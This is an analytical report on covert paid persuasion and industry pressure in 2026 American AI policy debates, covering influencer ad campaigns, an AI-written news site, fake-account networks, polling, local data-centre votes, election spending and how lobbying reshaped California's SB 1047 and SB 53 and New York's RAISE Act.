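These gaps matter most when somebody pays for messages that look spontaneous. In the cases below, a link to a payer is "documented" if a filing, disclosure or detailed report names the payer, "inferred" if technical or circumstantial evidence makes one payer more likely than the alternatives, and "suspected" if there is little evidence beyond odd behaviour and someone who benefits from it.

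Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar for each supporter. The payer is documented and the supporters are mostly real people, but it is less clear what they support. Some ads said that "Congress must act now", while the group's template letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Transformer notes that the other side also uses spin, since Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech" but takes money from Anthropic.

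In May 2026 *WIRED* published an investigation by the journalist Taylor Lorenz. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), Lorenz found that Build American AI had used outside firms to recruit "left-of-center" influencers for undisclosed ads on TikTok and Instagram. American election rules do not generally require influencers to tell their followers that a political group has paid them, so the ads may have been legal, but they deceived viewers, who might have judged the videos differently had they known about the sponsorship. Build American AI's involvement is documented, but the group keeps its donors private, so the original source of the money is not.

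### The AI-written news site

Most of the other evidence of covert persuasion comes from Model Republic, the publication of the Midas Project, which is a party to this dispute. OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project in 2025. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, writes many of the articles, and he says that an anonymous account linked to OpenAI's allies has attacked him personally. He therefore has a reason to conclude that OpenAI is involved, but he publishes much of his evidence, and readers can check it.

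In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only a written interview and wrote from a general address at The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named reporters or editors. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly machine-written. AI detectors make mistakes, but there was stronger evidence in the site's own code, which contained a button for generating a story draft and instructions for an "AI interviewer". Records also showed that the last step before publication took a median of 10 seconds, and that the site had published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

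It is therefore well documented that AI wrote most of Acutus. Who paid for it is much less certain, and Johnston's argument has several steps:

1. People had linked to Acutus only four times on X. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of those posts.
2. Articles on Acutus favoured causes that Novus's clients supported, and one quoted Hynes as a source.
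3. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client.
4. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.
5. About 15% of the articles concerned AI, and they tended to repeat arguments that Leading the Future makes.

The first two steps make it likely that Novus had something to do with the site, so that link is inferred, but the rest is suspicion. Targeted Victory has many clients and could have hired Novus for any of them, or Novus could have written about AI to impress a client who had not asked for it. To illustrate with invented figures, if there were a 70% chance that Novus ran the site, a 70% chance that in that case Targeted Victory ordered the AI articles, and a 70% chance that it then did so for Leading the Future, the chance of all three would be 34%. Johnston's headline, that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, is therefore too strong.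 In the text he writes more carefully that it "may be using" Acutus. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* said the links were "not a smoking gun".

Leading the Future and OpenAI distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). As of August, the site had published nothing since the story broke. Its operators were probably embarrassed, but that does not show who they were working for.

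One Acutus article came closer to silencing a critic than anything in the networks' election ads. John Sherman, a campaigner on AI risk who also runs a video production firm, had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. Acutus named his firm's clients and said it had asked each of them whether they intended to go on working with him. It reported that one had "privately indicated" it no longer did. Such questions put pressure on a campaigner's income. If a lab's allies paid for the article, it would be one of the clearest attempts to punish an outside critic, so the lack of evidence about who paid is especially important.

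### Anonymous accounts

In June 2026 Lorenz and the Midas Project reported on a network of anonymous accounts that mocked critics of the AI industry and attacked lawmakers. According to the Tech Oversight Project's summary, some posts used pictures of people with Down syndrome as punchlines. Almost everyone who shared the posts was connected to Leading the Future, including its leader, Josh Vlasto. OpenAI's Jason Kwon, who had defended the company's subpoenas, also shared some.

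The Tech Oversight Project claimed in its headline that Leading the Future was funding the accounts, but wrote in the text only that they were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. The connection to those people is inferred, and payment by Leading the Future is suspected. Vlasto and Kwon may have shared the posts simply because they enjoyed seeing their opponents insulted. Sharing them reflects badly on their judgement but isn't evidence that they paid for them. Lehane said that Leading the Future is "not OpenAI" weeks before this report appeared, so his remark was not a denial of it.

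The headline also accuses the accounts of "false-flag calls for violence", which would mean posing as AI's opponents and urging attacks. This is the most serious charge, particularly after the attacks on Sam Altman's home in April, because such posts could make peaceful campaigners look dangerous. However, the summary gives no example, so readers can't tell whether the posts were jokes imitating extremists or attempts to frame campaigners.

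### Influencers with tracking links

In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) had already suspected in January that someone was paying conservative influencers. More than a dozen of them had posted similar objections to the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and Johnston took the similarities as a hint of coordination. But people who share a political outlook often copy one another's arguments, and Johnston had no evidence of payment.

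Model Republic's November investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found better evidence by following the links in influencers' posts on X. The links briefly sent readers to an intermediate address, which recorded which influencer they came from, before taking them to the article. The address appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company, and some of the final links name the company as the source of the traffic. A 2023 version of the company's web code included terms under which it paid influencers for the clicks, sign-ups or donations they produced.

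More than 80 influencers had used such links in at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Urban Legend probably paid most of them, although the terms may have changed since 2023. Influencers may also agree with the sponsored posts they publish. Urban Legend declined to comment.

It is harder to establish who paid Urban Legend. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, so that payer is documented. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with links to David Sacks. This is reason to suspect that the group paid for these campaigns, but a publisher or writer can also pay to attract readers. Some campaigns praised Nvidia or defended its chip sales to China, but no published evidence shows that Nvidia paid for them.

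The campaigns are also hard to explain as a single industry attacking its critics. One of their most common claims was that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and not loyal enough to the Trump administration. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or in favour of safety measures. Urban Legend sells its services to clients with conflicting aims, and some of its AI clients may have been opponents of the labs.

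The same month, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described more than 400 apparently fake accounts that sided with Nvidia on chip exports. The accounts posed as ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. They replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former US security official who wants tighter export controls, and also attacked Amodei. Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The accounts also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that the operation was a business with several clients. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried but failed to find out who was behind them. It is unknown who paid for them, since an investor or a chip dealer could have had the same motive as Nvidia.

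| Case | Possible payer | Grade | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts against the chip bill | Unknown | Suspected | Offers or payments to the influencers |
| Undisclosed TikTok and Instagram ads | Build American AI | Documented | Already settled, except for the group's donors |
| AI-written news site | Leading the Future | Suspected | Novus's contracts with Targeted Victory |
| Anonymous accounts | Leading the Future | Suspected | The operators' names and employers |
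| Urban Legend's disclosed ad | Build American AI | Documented | Already settled, except for the group's donors |
| Urban Legend's other AI campaigns | Several, including Innovation Council Action | Suspected | Urban Legend's client list |
| Fake accounts favouring Nvidia | Unknown | Suspected | The operators' invoices |

### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 provoked a wave of attacks on people who worry about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, asks whether this was honest scepticism or a coordinated industry campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism (a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much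 AI safety work) is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Each line of attack became much more common immediately after the resignation.

Johnston concluded that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry and the White House had produced or amplified much of the criticism. He named Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the podcast *All-In* and a dark-money group called Alliance for the Future. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

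The study's method cannot show that anyone coordinated the criticism. Johnston chose the accounts because they took part, so we should expect them to have posted a lot of attacks. He also had no comparison group. Finding industry ties in half of the accounts, for example, would be unremarkable if half of all prominent accounts that discuss AI policy have such ties. He could have taken a random sample of accounts that discussed the resignation, had someone who didn't know their opinions look up their ties, and compared Coxon's critics and supporters. That would have shown whether industry ties were unusually common among the critics.

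The timing is also weak evidence. By Johnston's count, Coxon's post had 173 million views, and a post seen that widely would draw a sudden rise in both praise and criticism even without planning. Parker Thayer made a similar mistake from the opposite side when he treated the quick sharing of Coxon's post as a sign of a paid campaign. Identical wording or tracking links in the posts would have been better evidence in either case.

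A tie to the industry also doesn't prove payment. An investor at Andreessen Horowitz who calls effective altruism a cult may believe it, and may have invested in AI partly because he never took the warnings seriously. Some of the loudest commentators, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry. Jim Stewartson, who is on the left, dismissed the warnings because he thinks they are industry hype. Answering critics publicly is also not the same as silencing them, and the people and groups behind much of the campaign used their own names.

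The study supports a narrower conclusion. Sceptics had accused safety advocates of running a campaign with rich backers, and Johnston shows that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny too.

Leading the Future's part in the backlash also makes it harder to argue that the super PAC simply does what OpenAI wants, because OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was publicly endorsing ways to pace AI development in the same weeks. Either the super PAC was not following Altman, or people at the top of OpenAI were supporting both sides of the argument.

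### Paid messages on the safety side

Groups that warn about AI also pay online creators. The Future of Life Institute publicly advertises grants for videos and other content about the risks of AI, so the source of the money is on record. But viewers are unlikely to look up a creator's grants, so a creator who does not mention the money in the video misleads them in much the same way as an influencer paid by Build American AI. A grant for a year's work may also influence a creator more than a fee for a single post.

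Donors who worry about AI also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Coefficient Giving, supports reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, the outlet that investigated Build American AI's supporters. Tarbell says donors have no control over what it publishes. Anyone can check Transformer's figures against Google's and Meta's records of political ads, but outsiders can't check whether its editors would pursue a story about Public First as eagerly as they pursued the one about Build American AI.

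Somebody probably also paid for influencers to promote the three cautious articles in Urban Legend's campaigns. The payer's identity is as unclear as that of the one behind the articles that praised Nvidia. Model Republic deserves credit for reporting the cautious articles, since they did not fit its argument.

Most of the detailed investigations into hidden payments have come from people who favour stricter regulation. Johnston and his colleagues have much more reason to trace Leading the Future's contractors than Public First's. The Foundation for Freedom Online and Thayer have investigated the safety side, but they found associations and suspicious timing, not payments for covert posts. Hidden campaigns may be rarer on the safety side, or fewer people with the skill to find them may have looked.

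## Whether industry pressure has changed public opinion, news coverage and law

A company can spend millions on persuasion without changing anyone's mind, and a result it wanted might have happened anyway. Measuring the effect of industry pressure therefore means estimating what voters, editors and legislators would have done without it. The best method is an experiment that randomly assigns who receives a message. Without one, researchers can check whether a change began when the pressure did, or compare places that received different amounts of pressure.

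### American opinion of AI

Americans disliked AI before the industry began spending heavily on elections, and they dislike it at least as much now. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys that asked different questions, and in all five more people gave negative answers than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the ratio of mostly concerned to mostly excited people was about two to one.

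Most of the rise in concern came early. The share who were mainly concerned about AI was 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 52% by summer 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 50% in June 2025 and 52% a year later, a difference small enough to be sampling error. Leading the Future, the political network that wants light regulation, launched between those last two surveys and had no visible effect on AI's popularity.

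Gallup (2026), another long-running survey, found that attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from the year before.

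Opinion might have soured even faster without the industry's efforts. Any such effect was probably small, because most of the networks' ads did not mention AI and voters are hard to persuade. Researchers could measure the effect of pro-AI ads by showing them in randomly chosen areas, then polling those areas and others. Campaigns often test their ads in similar ways but rarely publish the results.

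The timing fits slightly better with the opposite theory, that labs frighten people on purpose. The heads of three labs signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, during the period when concern rose most. But ChatGPT was also spreading then, and extinction was not people's main worry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by the group Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that executives at several frontier labs were surprised to hear how negative opinion was, which would be odd if they had been trying to frighten people. It also cites Stanford figures showing that the share of people worldwide who expect more good than harm from AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, even though people in other countries had heard warnings from the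 same companies.

The growing partisan gap in concern about AI is more consistent with industry influence. In 2025 Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were concerned. In June 2026 the figures were 49% and 56%. The campaigns that paid conservative influencers to call labs "woke", or to defend chip sales, were aimed at Republicans and may have stopped their concern from rising too. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have had the same effect, and Republican voters heard about it far more often. Comparing Republicans who followed the paid influencers with similar Republicans who did not would help separate the two effects, though the groups could still differ because people choose whom to follow.

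### What changed after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation, and the warnings and attacks that followed it, made AI more important to voters but did not greatly change whether they liked it. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 55% of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The later poll also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but it reports no earlier figure for comparison.

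The importance people attach to AI did change. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks how many people put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

| Navigator survey | AI among top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| Early October 2026 | 21% |

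Navigator works mainly for progressive groups, but it asked the same question each time, so its politics can't easily explain the trend. The July incident at Hugging Face, Dario Amodei's September essay and the election campaign could all have contributed, and the figures were already rising before Coxon resigned. But they do rule out that the backlash against AI safety advocates that autumn, whoever was behind it, pushed the subject off the agenda.

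Even at 21%, AI was far behind the cost of living, at 61%. In a survey by The Argument, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought that it could cause human extinction but did not rank it as a top issue. A lobbyist who wants a legislator to ignore AI may therefore not need to change anybody's opinion if voters care more about other issues.

More people want AI development slowed than stopped. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) puts that majority at 64% of adults overall and 54% of Republicans in late September. But in the Quinnipiac poll, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference. Also in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of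 AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That partisan gap is much wider than Pew's, but the question was different.

### The local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a count by Fortune in which voters sided against data centres in 44 of 45 measures.

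The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The stricter reviews would not have applied to the data centre already approved there, and the mayor objected to treating the vote as a referendum on data centres, so the result may not have been much of an endorsement of the industry.

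These results don't represent national opinion well, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. The exit polls are better evidence. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community.

The votes are strong evidence that the industry could not get what it wanted from these towns, but weak evidence about the debate over AI risk. Residents mostly objected to electricity bills, noise and water use, which could lead someone to vote for a ban even if they think extinction by AI is a fantasy. A voter who fears extinction could also oppose a ban because the town needs the taxes. The companies that build data centres are also not always the labs that train the models.

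Local opposition to data centres has become one of the few forms of public pressure that directly hurt AI labs. Axios reported that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026.

### Who speaks in the news

In 2018, companies largely shaped how British journalists covered AI. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles from six British outlets for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. Elon Musk appeared in about 12% of the articles.

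Companies can get coverage like this without pressuring anyone. A product launch is news, and a reporter with two hours to file will probably call the company first because its press office answers the phone. The coverage may still favour the industry, because articles that begin with a product tend to focus on whether it works rather than whether anyone should build it.

Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They found that media attention to AI rose tenfold after the release, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and journalists associated AI more closely with danger. Companies may have kept their influence, since many of the best-known experts work for them. Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2025) compared coverage of AI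 risks in six countries and found that the emphasis differed between countries and, within the United States, between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, which suggests that no single industry message dominated everywhere.

These studies count who appears in articles, and none covers 2026. They don't measure pressure, because they can't show which articles an editor dropped after a call from a company or which sources refused to talk. Comparing publishers might come closer to measuring it. Since 2023 OpenAI has paid several of them, including Axel Springer and News Corp, to use their articles, while *The New York Times* is suing it. Researchers could compare each paid outlet's coverage of OpenAI before and after its deal with coverage at unpaid outlets over the same months. If coverage became gentler only at the paid outlets, money would be a likely reason. No such study appears to exist,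 so nobody knows what news coverage would look like without the industry's influence.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, studied this part of the debate in three online survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. They had registered their plans beforehand, which made it harder to pick out convenient results.

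Respondents were already much more concerned about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe. The catastrophe headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that stories about extinction reduce their concern about other harms.

But Hoes and Gilardi's participants read a few headlines on a single occasion. People who say that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms are usually worried about legislators and editors, and the study did not test whether it distracts them. A committee with time for four hearings has to choose its subjects, even if voters can worry about several risks at once.

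Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from real harms today. In their version, critics base this conclusion on four supposed effects of such talk: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

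Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention or resources away from present harms. Critics most often skip the last question. Even if talk of extinction had attracted the investment, which Swoboda and colleagues doubt, some of the extra money could pay for work on current problems. Similarly, a politician who proposes a law on future systems has distracted from deepfakes only if she would otherwise have proposed something about them.

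Later polls are consistent with the experiments. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans grew more concerned about the environmental effects of AI over the year to September 2026, a period with many warnings about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. If labs talk about extinction to distract the public from AI's other harms, they are not succeeding.

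### How candidates with AI money behind them fared

The AI super PACs succeeded in races their candidates were going to win anyway and did badly in competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts them together with the cryptocurrency groups. The side these groups supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided by the morning after the vote. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The groups advertised their success in safe seats, but it is weak evidence of their influence.

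The AI groups' own results were also poor. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to Stan, and so did the South Carolina candidate they spent the most on in the general election. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and so is not neutral, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First's own largest investment was in support of Alex Bores, who lost the New York primary.

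AI money may not have cost these candidates their seats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and in a year like that many Republicans lose regardless of who pays for their advertising. Chow also thinks opposition to data centres helped the Democrats. They won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that took a hard line against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The exit polls leave some doubt about how much the issue helped. Most voters who opposed data centres chose Democrats, but the Republicans among them mostly voted Republican anyway, which suggests that party loyalty mattered more to them.

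Research on older campaigns gives some idea of how the same races would have gone without the money. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. They found that campaigns could be more persuasive in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Bores ran in a primary, so attack ads might have mattered. But his supporters outspent his attackers, so the attacks could explain his defeat only if they were far more persuasive than the replies.

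The election may also affect whether legislators write AI bills, which the results would not show. A legislator who watched Bores lose may decide not to write one, but she may also decide to write one after watching Texas elect a critic of data centres. Comparing the bills that members of Congress introduce in 2027 with those they introduced before the election might show which lesson they drew. Voters also seem to have influenced the spenders. Sledge reports that AI super PACs changed their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

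### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Industry pressure had its clearest effect on the wording of laws. California is a good example because companies made many of their requests in public letters. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early drafts would have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a developer over unsafe practices before anyone was harmed.

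In July Anthropic objected to both provisions and wrote that it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. In August he dropped the agency and limited such lawsuits to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The public record rarely shows such a close match between a company's request and a change to a bill. Wiener said the amendments responded to the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, though he had not accepted everything the company asked for.

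OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed even the amended bill, as did some academics and several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The companies' opposition probably made Newsom's veto considerably more likely, but he may also have found the arguments against the bill convincing. He vetoed only about one in six of the bills that reached him that year, so a signature was the normal outcome. Shortly before his decision, he said he was worried that the bill might harm the state's AI industry, particularly open-source developers. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill applied to models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.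 The companies had made both arguments, but so had people who did not work for them.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which asks much less of developers.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
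| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Some of the difference came from expert advice rather than lobbying. After the veto, Newsom consulted a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and some form of outside verification. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines in July. But the group was not entirely independent of the industry. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and runs an AI start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz has invested.

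The July draft required audits from 2030. By September, the bill had dropped that requirement and gave smaller companies lighter duties, using the kind of revenue threshold that Anthropic had proposed. The experts' report was not the reason for dropping the audits, because the experts had favoured outside checks. Industry objections or Wiener's wish to avoid a second veto are more likely reasons. These two explanations are nearly the same if he expected a veto because Newsom had listened to companies the year before.

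In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers that followed certain federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules. The final law gave OpenAI less than it asked for, because it only lets the state accept incident reports that a developer makes under an equivalent federal rule.

Safety groups got an AI law passed in California, but company lobbying made it weaker. Without that lobbying, the state would probably have had a law much like SB 1047 in 2024. If safety groups hadn't campaigned either, it might not have had a law.

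New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and brought much of the text into line with SB 53. Technology companies had lobbied for changes, but Hochul also had a practical reason to want the same rules as California.

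Congress did not pass the law that many in the AI industry wanted most, a ban on state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill, and supporters failed again that December when they tried to add one to the annual defence bill.

### Pressure from government

Government officials can also change what companies say and what states enact, and their influence can be mistaken for industry's. Days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that passed burdensome ones. A governor who weakened a bill that month might have been trying to avoid a fight with the federal government. But that federal pressure was partly industry pressure too, because the order served companies that had asked Congress for the same thing,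 and the venture capitalist David Sacks helped to shape it.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a clearer case of government acting against a lab. After the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

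The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because a government can have a lawful reason to avoid a supplier and still retaliate against it for what it says. The California ruling is unusual in this debate because the court examined the motive for an act against a speaker and found retaliation. No court has made such a finding about OpenAI's subpoenas or exit contracts.

It is harder to judge whether the pressure changed what Anthropic says. The company kept its restrictions on military use and went to court, and two months after it lost the appeal, Amodei called for stricter federal law than he had before. But when Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering in October 2025, Amodei replied with a statement that stressed how much it agreed with the administration. A lab that softens its warnings may be protecting its sales, but it may also be afraid of the government. Other companies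 with federal contracts have watched this happen. If their executives now say less about surveillance or weapons, outsiders could easily blame greed when the cause was pressure from officials.
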